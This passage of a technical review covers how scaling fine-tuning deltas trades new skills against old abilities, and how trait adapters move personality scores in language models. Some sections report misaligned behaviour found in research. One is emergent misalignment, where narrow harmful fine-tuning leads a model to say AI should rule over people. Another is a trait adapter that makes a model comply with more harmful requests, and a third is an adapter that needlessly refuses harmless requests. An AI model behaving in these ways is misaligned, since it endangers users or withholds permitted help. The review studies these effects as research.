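At full strength, evolutionary search seems twice as effective as GRPO, but if the robot has to keep 90 per cent success on its other tasks, the GRPO adapter adds almost four times as much height. Comparing adapters of different sizes at full strength can mislead in the same way. The 384-parameter GRPO adapter scored higher than the 256-parameter one at full strength (3.16 against 2.93) but lower at matched retention (1.26 against 1.65).

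They also compared adapters at matched distance by scaling every delta to a norm of 85 units. Full-strength deltas averaged 138 units for GRPO and 186 for evolutionary search (leaving out the smallest adapters), so reaching 85 units takes a c of about 0.62 for a typical GRPO adapter and 0.46 for a typical evolutionary search adapter. At equal norm, any remaining difference in height must come from the direction of the delta.

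At this distance, doubling the number of parameters increased the height score by about 43 per cent for GRPO and 17 per cent for evolutionary search, while success on the held-out tasks was similar. Tcheng and Zhu suggest that evolutionary search has more trouble finding useful directions as the number of parameters grows, because it relies only on which variations did best overall, while GRPO can credit individual actions.

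Someone choosing between adapters needs to compare them at matched retention, which shows how much new behaviour each adds for the same loss of old ability. Comparing them at matched distance from the base model helps explain the result, but two adapters that have moved equally far can do very different amounts of damage to old abilities.

### Testing whether training went too far

A sweep over c can also show whether fine-tuning moved the weights further than the new skill required. In PEFT-Arena, Huang and colleagues used it this way on language models they had fine-tuned on mathematics or medicine. They measured retention as the average score on three tests of instruction following, factual questions and general reasoning.

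A rank-8 LoRA adapter trained on 50,000 mathematics examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 35.3 to 42.5 but lowered its general average from 47.0 to 39.2. Instruction following fell from 45.3 to 34.5 and factual questions from 26.4 to 16.7. General reasoning fell only from 69.2 to 66.4, so a retention test made up of reasoning puzzles would have missed most of the damage.

They found that supervised fine-tuning consistently went past a better setting, which they call overshoot. Reducing the strength brought back general ability and kept much of the gain on the new task. Their clearest figures come from a rotation adapter, scaled along a curved path that keeps it a rotation. At a coefficient of 0.4, it scored 48.1 on mathematics and 47.5 on general ability, compared with 46.9 and 44.4 at full strength. The version trained on medicine kept its medical score, and its general score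 rose from 42.4 to 48.2, slightly above the base model's.

Their results for the straight line between the same base and mathematics fine-tune are puzzling. At all five settings from 0.1 to 0.9, the mathematics score was between 43.9 and 44.6 and the general score between 43.6 and 44.5. The base scored 35.3 on mathematics and 47.0 on the general measure, so nearly all of the change would have to happen in the first tenth of the line and almost none in the next eight tenths. Scores could in principle change this way along a smooth path, but an error in merging or testing the models seems at least as likely. These results are therefore weak evidence for preferring the curved path.

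Huang and colleagues concluded that stopping training early could not reach the best trade-off between general ability and skill on the new task. They plotted one against the other for checkpoints saved during training and for models interpolated from the final one, and the two sets followed quite different curves. Interpolation scales down everything learned over the whole run, including what the model learned after an early checkpoint was saved.

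A single coefficient for all layers may also be too coarse. Huang and colleagues shrank each layer's change separately, using the layer that had changed least as the reference. For the rank-8 LoRA adapter above, this raised the mathematics score from 42.5 to 44.9 and the general score from 39.2 to 43.1. The resulting model no longer lies on the line between the base and the fine-tune. The rule needs no sweep, which lowers the risk of accidentally tuning it to the test questions.

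When training does little damage to general ability, interpolation has less to restore. A LoRA adapter trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, using rewards for correct answers, gained 11.6 points in mathematics and 1.3 in general ability. On medicine, the same method gained only 0.7 points and lost 4.2 in general ability, so reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model keeps its general ability.

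### When the curve is irregular

All of these sweeps started from a fine-tune that had the new skill at c = 1. The video adapters in *DART* had largely lost their effect when the researchers moved them from a 40-step generator to a four-step one. *DART* scores each adapter by dividing its effect on the four-step model by its effect on the 40-step one. A score of 1 means the adapter kept its full effect, and a negative score means it pushed the videos the wrong way.

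The averages given earlier, which peaked at 0.12 at c = 0.75 and fell to −0.46 at full strength, cover only six adapters. The adapters' scores at full strength ranged from −1.27 to 0.34. The lowest score alone reduces the average by 0.21, so one or two adapters could have produced the irregular pattern. The researchers had already excluded two other adapters that had almost no effect on the original model, because dividing by a number close to zero would have made their scores meaningless.

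Lowering the strength mainly limited the harm. No setting in the sweep recovered more than about 12 per cent of the adapters' function, and video quality was about the same at 0.75 as at full strength. The researchers' alternative realigns each adapter with the new model and gives each of 32 pieces of the adapter its own coefficient. It produced better videos, but its average score of 0.135 was barely higher than that of the best single coefficient. Interpolation therefore works poorly for an adapter whose directions no longer suit the model.

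A curve can also have steps when both endpoint models work well. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) interpolates between models that answer directly and models that write out long reasoning first, and reports three stages with distinct behaviour. The trade-off here is between accuracy and the compute needed to generate long answers. If a model starts to reason at length only after c passes some threshold, settings just above and below it can differ more than settings far apart within one stage. A sweep in increments of 0.25 could easily miss the boundary.

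### Choosing the coefficient

Most of these studies try several values of c and highlight the best. If a study uses the same test questions to choose the value and to score it, the score is biased upwards, because the chosen value is likely to have come out on top partly by chance.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions at each of five settings, and its true accuracy is 50 per cent at all of them. The random error in each score then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five scores would be 2.9 points too high on average. In a real sweep, the model answers most questions the same way at neighbouring settings, so the errors overlap and the bias is smaller, but it does not disappear. If c = 1 is one of the settings, the best score can never be lower than the fine-tune's, so a table of best settings shows an improvement or a tie even when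 interpolation achieves nothing.

Choosing a coefficient by its test scores is riskier when the tests are small. Huang and colleagues list the best coefficient for several adapters after reinforcement learning in mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts is correct. For a LoRA adapter trained for 500 steps, c = 0.3 raised the share of solved problems from 73.8 to 75.3 per cent. That share is averaged over three tests, one of which has only 30 problems, so solving one more problem there adds 1.1 points to the average. If they chose 0.3 using these same scores, the gain could easily be luck. The rise in general ability, from 43.3 to 48.1, is more convincing because it is larger.

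The standard remedy is to choose c on one set of questions, the validation set, and report the score on a separate set. This applies to retention as well as to the new skill. In the robot experiment, Tcheng and Zhu chose the matched settings from sweeps on the same eight held-out tasks they used to measure success rates. This cannot explain a 39-point recovery, but it adds some doubt to closer comparisons, such as the one between the 256- and 384-parameter adapters. They could have chosen c on four of the tasks and reported results on the other four.

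Choosing a value by validation requires examples of the old abilities that matter, and someone who releases a general-purpose model may not know which abilities those are. A value fixed in advance, such as the 0.5 that Wortsman and colleagues recommended, avoids the selection bias but can work poorly for a particular model. The YOLOX detector, for example, scored 13 points lower on its new task at 0.5 than at 0.75.

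## Turning traits up and down in language models

Politeness and agreeableness can't be checked against correct answers, as bird names and mathematics problems can, so researchers score them with a classifier, a questionnaire or a second language model. Three studies have scored traits this way across a range of coefficients, and in all of them the score generally rose with the coefficient. Their results differ more when the coefficient is negative and when several traits are combined.

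### Five writing styles

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, worked with politeness, formality, simplicity, sentiment and humour. For each attribute they trained two LoRA adapters on the language model Llama-2-7B, one for each extreme. The formal and informal adapters learned from contrasting texts drawn from Yahoo Answers, for example, and the simple and complex ones from easy short stories and chapters of novels. They then moved along the line between the two fine-tunes:

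W(t) = W0 + (1 − t)Δ− + tΔ+

For politeness, t = 0 gives the impolite fine-tune and t = 1 gives the polite one. The base model is generally not on the line between them, as with the positive and negative GPT-2 models, so the model at t = 0.5 blends the two kinds of training rather than being a weakened version of one. Most of the adapters' weights were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, although some opposite pairs were less so.

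Each interpolated model wrote three continuations of each of 1,000 story prompts. For each attribute, such as politeness, a RoBERTa-based classifier estimated the probability that a continuation had that attribute, and this probability was the trait score.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, all five scores rose smoothly. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly in a straight line, while sentiment and humour levelled off at one or both ends, as probabilities do near their limits. In text samples from a prompt about a rip in time, the informal model replied with "LOL", the model at t = 0.3 used capitals and exclamation marks, and the models at 0.7 and 1 wrote ordinary sentences. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles never exceeded that of the worse fine-tune.

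Scores mostly continued their trend outside this range, down to about t = −1 and up to about t = 2. Beyond those points they became erratic and perplexity rose sharply, so the text was probably breaking down. At t = 2 the model is W0 + 2Δ+ − Δ−, which doubles Δ+ and also subtracts Δ−. If the two deltas are equally long and at right angles, this model is 2.24 times as far from the base as the polite fine-tune.

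A later version of the work compares interpolation with training a model directly for an intermediate trait level. For each t, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned a model on a mixture that took a fraction t of its examples from one extreme and the rest from the other, then compared its trait score with the interpolated model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.051 for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the differences for four other models.

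| Model | Sentiment | Politeness | Formality | Simplicity | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.157 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.061 |

Interpolation came close to the result of training on mixed data for politeness and formality, but was less accurate for humour and simplicity. The two kinds of model are the same at t = 0 and t = 1, so if the averages include these endpoints, the differences in between are somewhat larger than those in the table. Models with the same average score can also write different texts. A model trained on half polite and half impolite examples might write some stories of each kind, while an interpolated model with the same average might write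 mildly polite ones throughout.

To control several attributes at once, they gave each attribute i its own coefficient tᵢ and a share λᵢ of the total, with the shares adding up to 1:

W = W0 + Σ λᵢ[(1 − tᵢ)Δ−ᵢ + tᵢΔ+ᵢ]

Changing one attribute's coefficient mostly changed only that attribute's score. However, with five equal shares, each attribute contributes only a fifth of its delta, so each added attribute dilutes the others. Some attributes also affected each other's scores. In mixtures of the humorous, formal and simple adapters, the humour and formality scores were high when a different adapter had most of the share, and most neutral when the shares were roughly equal. Scores still changed as expected unless a correlated adapter's share exceeded about 0.4 to 0.6.

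### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, scaled the Big Five, the traits many psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for the high and low ends of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time. They then subtracted the base model's weights from those of each of the ten fine-tunes and called the resulting whole-model deltas personality vectors.

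Multiplying each vector by twenty coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 produced 200 models. Here the line starts at the base model, so the coefficient is c.

The researchers measured personality mainly with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. Language models often answer such questionnaires unreliably when asked to rate themselves, so the researchers put the questions to them in an interview-style conversation, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers also had each model describe itself in 300 words and used LIWC-22, a program that analyses word use, to extract linguistic features related to each trait.

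For every trait, the correlation between the coefficient and the questionnaire score was above 0.9, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Scores for agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, almost the whole scale. The traits kept strengthening beyond c = 1. At c = 1, the model with the low-agreeableness vector wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it reach its goal. At c = 2, it called the reader a pawn it would use and then discard. Instruction following, measured with AlpacaEval, was stable over the whole range.

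A correlation can be above 0.9 even when the relationship is far from a straight line. In the earlier example where the log-odds rise from −6 to +2, the midpoint gives only 13 per cent of the change in probability, but the correlation between c and the probability is 0.93 over eleven evenly spaced settings of c from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues' result supports the claim that raising c raises the trait, but it doesn't establish that c = 0.5 gives half the effect.

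The same coefficient also moved different traits by very different amounts, because the base model's scores were not in the middle of the scale. It already scored 4.24 out of 5 for agreeableness, so the high-agreeableness fine-tune could raise the score only slightly, by 0.45, while the low-agreeableness fine-tune lowered it by 2.91. For neuroticism, the imbalance was reversed, and the high fine-tune raised the score by 1.81 while the low one lowered it by 0.37.

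### Subtracting a trait

If a vector for low agreeableness makes a model less agreeable, subtracting it might make the model more agreeable. Sun and colleagues tested this with c = −1 for all ten vectors. The table compares the resulting questionnaire scores with those of the base model and the ordinary fine-tunes.

| Trait | Base | High-trait fine-tune | Low-trait fine-tune | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
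|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the high-trait vectors lowered every score, as hoped. Subtracting the low-trait vectors should have raised the scores above the base. The paper's text describes an increase, but its figures show all five scores below the base, although extraversion barely moved. For every trait, the score was higher after subtracting the low-trait vector than after subtracting the high-trait vector, so the vectors do contain some information about direction, but not enough to produce the opposite trait.

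A straight-line prediction fails badly for agreeableness. Adding the high-trait vector raised the score by 0.45, but subtracting it lowered the score by 1.64 rather than the predicted 0.45. Subtracting the low-trait vector lowered the score by 0.64, although the prediction was a rise to the top of the scale.

After subtraction, the models' answers included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. This suggests that all ten fine-tunes had learned to converse like a person with a personality, and that subtracting any of their deltas weakened this shared skill. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, which fits this explanation. A model that denies having feelings will probably score low for neuroticism and extraversion even if neither trait has been reversed.

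### Adding five traits together

Sun and colleagues also added five vectors at once, one for each trait. Choosing the high or low end of each trait gives 2⁵ = 32 personalities. They built all 32 at coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They went no higher because instruction following declined when the five coefficients added up to more than 2.

They compared plain addition with DaRE, which randomly sets a share of each delta's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If half the entries are removed, for example, the rest are doubled. This is meant to reduce interference between vectors that change the same weights. They also tried TIES-Merging, which discards small changes and keeps only those that agree in sign. The table gives the average correlation between a trait's intended strength and its score. The first row shows the result of describing the five traits in the prompt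 instead of changing the weights.

| Method | Questionnaire | Linguistic features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 |
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Plain addition with DaRE | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.577 | 0.209 |
| TIES-Merging with DaRE | 0.623 | 0.282 |

A narrower range of coefficients could explain the fall in correlation from above 0.9 for single traits to 0.575 for combined ones, which the researchers interpret as strong interference. The single-trait sweeps went up to 2, while the combined ones stopped at 0.4, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when the trait responds to the coefficient just as well. If the score rises linearly with constant random scatter, and low-trait vectors count as negative coefficients, a correlation of 0.95 over the single-trait range would drop to about 0.57 over the narrower one without any interference. The improvement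 from DaRE is better evidence of interference because it comes from comparing models over the same range.

The decline in instruction following also suggests that the vectors interfere. Five vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.3, each scaled by 0.4, move the weights 1.33 times as far as one vector at full strength. Single vectors were scaled up to c = 2, which moves the weights further, without a noticeable decline. Distance from the base therefore doesn't seem to explain why the combined models declined so early.

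Prompting controlled the questionnaire scores best by a wide margin, but DaRE did slightly better on the linguistic features. With plain addition, the intended strength explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in those features. A model could describe itself as extraverted in the interview but use few of the words associated with extraversion in its self-description.

Personality vectors also worked on models derived from the same base for other purposes. Sun and colleagues combined 0.6 times the delta of a model trained to play historical characters with 1.4 times a personality vector. Adding the high-extraversion vector this way raised the Beethoven character's extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9. On a Korean version of the base, the high vector raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44, but the low vector lowered it only to 3.00. The vectors had been trained on English dialogues, so their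 effect does not depend entirely on English wording.

### Amplifiers and suppressors

Baines and colleagues' *Persona Cartography* (2026) is the most extensive study of trait adapters so far. It covers six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. For each Big Five trait, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter to amplify the trait and another to suppress it. They ran their fullest tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base Sun, Baek and Kim had used.

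The training began with a short "constitution" that described the intended character as high or low in one trait and unchanged in the others. A larger teacher model used it to write pairs of answers, one that fitted the description and one that did not. The model being trained learned to prefer the fitting answer, then trained on its own reflections and conversations in character. It therefore learned both to behave in character and to describe itself that way.

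Baines and colleagues scored free-form answers from −4 to 4 with a judge model, which they calibrated against a panel validated by people. They also used TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire about how the model would identify itself. All ten adapters moved their own trait more than any other, although none was completely independent of the rest. As the coefficient increased, the target trait moved in the intended direction largely without reversals. The change was not necessarily linear and could include plateaus or sudden steps.

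Here, multiplying an adapter by −1 reversed its effect, so amplifiers suppressed their trait and suppressors amplified it. The clearest example comes from a test that gave Gemma-3-27B impossible problems over eight turns of conversation, which tends to make this model write increasingly desperate messages. The neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration in its answers, and the suppressor reduced it. The negated amplifier had a similar effect to the suppressor, and the negated suppressor had a similar effect to the amplifier.

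When Baines and colleagues combined an adapter that amplifies extraversion with one that suppresses conscientiousness, the score for each target trait was close to its value with that adapter alone. Scores for the other three traits were harder to predict. With five adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU performance generally stayed steady until the coefficients added up to about 2, then became much more likely to decline. The limit depended on which adapters they combined and was higher for larger models.

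Extreme settings sometimes changed the form of an answer as well as the personality it expressed. The team trained adapters, with mixed success, on a model that had learned only from text written before 1930. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting place, this model gave a long, irritable complaint with the conscientiousness suppressor set to 1.5, but only "by not going back" at 2. This is only one pair of samples, but a judge scoring the second reply would have very little text in which to find any trait.

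The effect seems to need little of the adapter's capacity. Baines and colleagues trained at rank 64, but the traits remained strong when they reduced the rank, even to 1. They also applied the adapters to interpolations between the pretrained Llama model and its instruction-tuned version. The adapters had been trained on the instruction-tuned model, but they still worked only a quarter of the way from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned one. The results got worse closer to the pretrained model, possibly because such models are bad at answering multiple-choice questions.

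### Side effects and the control adapter

The agreeableness suppressor also made Llama-3.1-8B comply with more harmful requests, although a less agreeable model might be expected to refuse more often. The constitution's definition of agreeableness included altruism, trust and compliance, so suppressing the trait may have reduced the model's concern for others as well as its willingness to go along with them.

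Increasing agreeableness had the opposite drawback. The model resisted more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but it also refused more harmless requests. No single adapter reduced both kinds of error. Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers at suitable strengths did better, with fewer successful jailbreaks and only a small increase in needless refusals.

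Some of the apparent effects of trait training may come from the training procedure itself. To check this, Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter in the same way but with a constitution telling the model not to vary in any of the five traits. The control still behaved differently from the base model, most strikingly in mistaken apologies, where the model apologizes after a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. It changed the rate of these apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did, and it also affected Gemma's frustration.

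Comparing the amplifier only with the base model would attribute the whole change to agreeableness. If the amplifier changes the apology rate by 20 points and the control changes it by 18 in the same direction, agreeableness accounts for only about 2 points, assuming the two effects add. Halving c halves both the trait's and the procedure's contributions to the weights, so an amplifier at c = 0.5 should be compared with the control at c = 0.5.

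The control isn't perfectly neutral either, because an instruction to be average in every trait is still an instruction about personality and may make the model blander or more cautious than the base. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether this instruction or another part of the procedure caused the change.

Other results also suggest that the adapters share a common component. The team applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies, to the ten adapters and the unmodified model. One component cleanly separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters, both amplifiers and suppressors. The team tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters lost their trait effects. In a separate experiment, the team trained an amplifier and a suppressor for "initiative", a trait derived from the model's own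 conversations rather than from human psychology. Both adapters lowered a second trait, epistemic caution. Since opposite trait instructions should not shift caution in the same direction, this too may be an effect of the procedure.

### An abrupt change during training

The trait curves above are mostly gradual, but research on emergent misalignment has found a sudden change. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to give risky financial advice may tell users that AI should rule over people.

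In 2025, researchers built small, easier-to-study versions of this phenomenon, which they called model organisms. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked them open-ended questions about other subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

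A single rank-1 adapter in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model was enough to make the model give misaligned answers. It did so 21.5 per cent of the time after training on financial advice, 16 per cent after medical advice and 9.5 per cent after sports advice. More than 99.5 per cent of the answers remained coherent.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes this line of work and reports that the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change was visible in the adapter's parameters and in how scaling the adapter affected misalignment. The paper also cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the gradient's size peaked substantially before behaviour changed, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

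This is a jump over training steps, not over c. Training can rotate an adapter's direction, while scaling by a positive c only changes its length. Suppose the direction that produces misalignment is (0, 1), and the adapter points along (1, 0) before the critical window and along (0, 1) after it. Multiplying the early adapter by 10 gives (10, 0), which has no component in the harmful direction. Multiplying the late adapter by 0.5 gives (0, 0.5), a weaker version of the harmful change. Checkpoints on either side of the window can therefore respond differently to scaling, even if the finished adapter has no sudden threshold between c = 0 and c = 1.

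The rank-1 adapter sits in one layer and writes directly to the residual stream, the running signal that each layer adds its output to. For a fixed prompt, the adapter's contribution there is exactly proportional to c, so any abrupt response to c would have to arise later in the computation.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) revisits the phenomenon by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then good advice, then harmful advice again, and also in the opposite order. This tests for hysteresis, where a model's state depends on the order of its training and not just on the latest data. The sequence again varies training rather than c. In a sweep over c, confusing c with the total scale would make the rank-1 version look harmless, because its alpha is 256 and a total scale of 0.5 therefore gives c = 0.002.

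### How the trait studies compare

The three trait studies all found that traits respond to scaling, but they measured different lines with different instruments.

| | Writing styles | Personality vectors | Amplifiers and suppressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was scaled | Pairs of LoRA adapters | Deltas over the whole model | Single LoRA adapters |
| Ends of the line | Two opposite fine-tunes | Base and one fine-tune | Base and one fine-tune |
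| Trait score | Classifier's probability | Questionnaire rated by a GPT model; linguistic features | Judge model; multiple-choice questionnaire |
| Shape of the curve | Nearly straight for three styles, plateaus for two | Correlation above 0.9 | Largely without reversals |
| Effect of a negative coefficient | Trend continued to about −1 | Score fell whichever end was subtracted | Trait reversed |

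The nearly straight politeness curve was measured between a polite and an impolite fine-tune, so it doesn't show how politeness changes between an ordinary model and a polite one. The other two studies used the same setup as someone with a single politeness adapter, and their results support expecting a steady increase but not a particular amount at c = 0.5.

A negative coefficient also means something different on the line between two fine-tunes. At t = −1, the politeness model is W0 + 2Δ− − Δ+, which adds the impolite delta twice and subtracts the polite delta. Its impoliteness therefore doesn't show that subtracting the polite delta alone would make the model impolite.

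The other two studies tested subtraction on the same base model and got opposite results, probably because of the angles between their deltas. In *Persona Cartography*, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor, so reversing one moved the weights partly towards the other. The personality vectors all had positive similarities with each other, including those for opposite ends of a trait. With a similarity of 0.3, subtracting the low-trait vector moves the weights away from the high-trait fine-tune by 0.3 times the vector's length.

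The training data probably caused this difference. Sun and colleagues trained each model to imitate dialogues, so all ten learned the same conversational manner. Baines and colleagues trained on preferences between two answers from the same teacher, which largely cancels what the answers share. When they instead took the rejected answers from the model they were training, the amplifiers and suppressors no longer fell on opposite sides of the unmodified model along the main principal components. So whether a negative coefficient reverses a trait seems to depend heavily on what the training examples were contrasted with.

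## Other ways to get a half-strength model

Besides averaging weights, someone who wants half of a fine-tune's effect could combine the outputs of the base model and the fine-tune, stop training early, mix neutral examples into the training data, or scale a correction to the network's internal activations. These methods usually give different models because each halves something different.

### Mixing outputs

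The simplest mixture runs either the base or the fine-tune on each prompt, chosen by a coin toss. If an answer has probability 0.01 under the base and 0.81 under the fine-tune, it appears with the average probability, 0.41. This takes no more computation than running one model, although both must be available. Each answer comes entirely from one model, so if the fine-tune is polite, users get its usual polite replies half the time and the base's replies the other half.

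The alternative is to multiply the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−λ) p₁(y)^λ

Here p₀ is the base's probability for the answer y, p₁ is the fine-tune's, and λ is the fine-tune's share of the mixture. The coefficient on the weights is still c. At λ = 0.5, the answer above gets √(0.01 × 0.81) = 0.09 before rescaling. If there is only one other possible answer, that other answer gets √(0.99 × 0.19) = 0.43, and rescaling gives the first answer a probability of about 0.17.

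The product is small whenever either model gives an answer a low probability. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) describes the product mixture as a compromise measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) over answers drawn from p, so it is large when p often produces answers that q almost never would. The product mixture is the distribution p that minimizes

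(1 − λ)KL(p‖p₀) + λKL(p‖p₁)

Swapping the order inside each divergence makes the coin toss the best compromise instead.

Multiplying probabilities amounts to averaging logits. In the example, the log-odds are −4.60 for the base and 1.45 for the fine-tune. Their average is −1.57, which corresponds to the same 0.17. The weight midpoint would give exactly this result if every logit changed linearly with c, so weight interpolation approximates the product mixture, not the coin toss. Rofin and colleagues found almost identical positivity curves for weight and logit mixing, which is consistent with this.

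The approximation can be poor when the two models are far apart. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) compared weight and logit mixing on pairs of image classifiers that they had trained separately and then rearranged so their units matched. When the mixture was close to either classifier, the two methods gave similar accuracy but substantially different logits. With coefficients chosen on separate validation images, logit mixing scored 95.8 per cent, weight mixing 95.2 and the original classifiers 95.0. The difference should be smaller for a base model and its fine-tune, which are usually much closer together, but similar scores alone don't show that two mixtures give the same answers.

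### Doubling the penalty in preference training

For models trained on preferences, the product mixture has an exact meaning. This kind of training often looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the answers π gives, π_ref is the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Now define

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

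where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best model is therefore π_β itself. Mixing it with the base gives

π_ref^(1−λ) π_β^λ = π_ref exp(λr/β) / Z^λ

Z^λ is the same for every answer, so rescaling removes it and leaves the formula for π_β with β/λ in place of β. The product mixture is therefore the best model for a penalty of β/λ, and λ = 0.5 corresponds to doubling the penalty.

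In the two-answer example, fine-tuning raised the log-odds by 6.04. If β was 0.1, the rewards of the two answers must differ by 0.604. Doubling β to 0.2 halves the rise to 3.02. The log-odds are then −1.57, and the probability is again 0.17.

The result assumes that training found the best possible model, which real training only approaches. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states this assumption when it uses the same result to estimate models at nearby penalties without training them. Training a politeness adapter by imitation involves no reward or penalty. One can still treat the adapted model as the best model for the reward β ln(p₁/p₀), but this only restates the difference between the two models.

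### From whole answers to tokens and weights

The derivation rescales the probabilities of whole answers, because the reward depends on the whole answer. This requires a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) rescales at each token instead. It averages the two models' logits for the next token, draws a token from the resulting distribution, and repeats.

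Token-by-token mixing gives a different distribution from the exact mixture when the models disagree more after some openings than after others. Suppose both models start a reply with "I'm sorry" half the time and "That's" half the time. After "I'm sorry" they continue identically, but after "That's" the base is blunt 99 per cent of the time and the fine-tune is courteous 99 per cent of the time. Token-by-token mixing keeps each opening at 50 per cent. The exact mixture starts with "I'm sorry" 83 per cent of the time, because the square roots of the products of the two models' probabilities add up to only 0.2 after "That's", compared with 1 after "I'm sorry".

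*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the KL divergence of a whole answer that helps explain the difference. The divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, in text that the model itself generates. An opening that leads to disagreement later therefore increases the total, but token-by-token mixing doesn't account for that increase.

Liu and colleagues compared their approximation with models retrained at each penalty. When they rewarded a small summarizer for keeping summaries within a set length range, the mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. A larger language model also generally judged the two models' summaries of Reddit posts to be similar in quality. On a second measure, whether a model gave preferred summaries a higher probability, the gap widened for λ above 1.

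They then used the method to choose a penalty for Zephyr-7B, a chat model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed near its peak at λ = 0.5, so they retrained the model with the penalty doubled. The retrained model scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original. The original preference training had reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 36.5 to 12.7 per cent. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell only to 30.0 per cent, making the loss about 73 per cent smaller.

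Mixing logits doubles decoding time and memory, because both models have to process every token. Keeping the adapter unmerged avoids most of the extra memory, since the two passes can share the base weights, but decoding still takes twice as long. Averaging the weights avoids the extra time and memory but adds another approximation, because averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their logits. Liu and colleagues tried this on Zephyr and found that it worked but performed worse than mixing logits.

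In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid running two models by training one to imitate the mixture. They started with a reasoning model and a version of it fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems with less text. After 200 steps of training on an even mixture of the two, the new model used 17 per cent fewer tokens than the original, about half of the full fine-tune's 34 per cent reduction. Its gain in accuracy was much more than half of the full fine-tune's. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 38.3 per cent, compared with 30.0 for the original and 37.5 for the full fine-tune. The two highest scores differ by only two answers out of 240.

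Another experiment added a trainable layer to the bottom of each of four models and trained that layer on preferences. It then ran each prompt with and without the layer and combined the logits from the two runs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Without the layer | Even mixture | With the layer | Share of the gain at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.83% | 7.28% | 11.53% | 51% |
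| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.06% | 12.19% | 20.45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.55% | 4.75% | 9.13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.42% | 14.19% | 25.74% | 43% |

Logits exactly halfway can thus give noticeably less than half the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer to shorten a model's reasoning, the amount of reasoning changed most around λ = 0.5. An uneven response to c is therefore not always caused by the weights.

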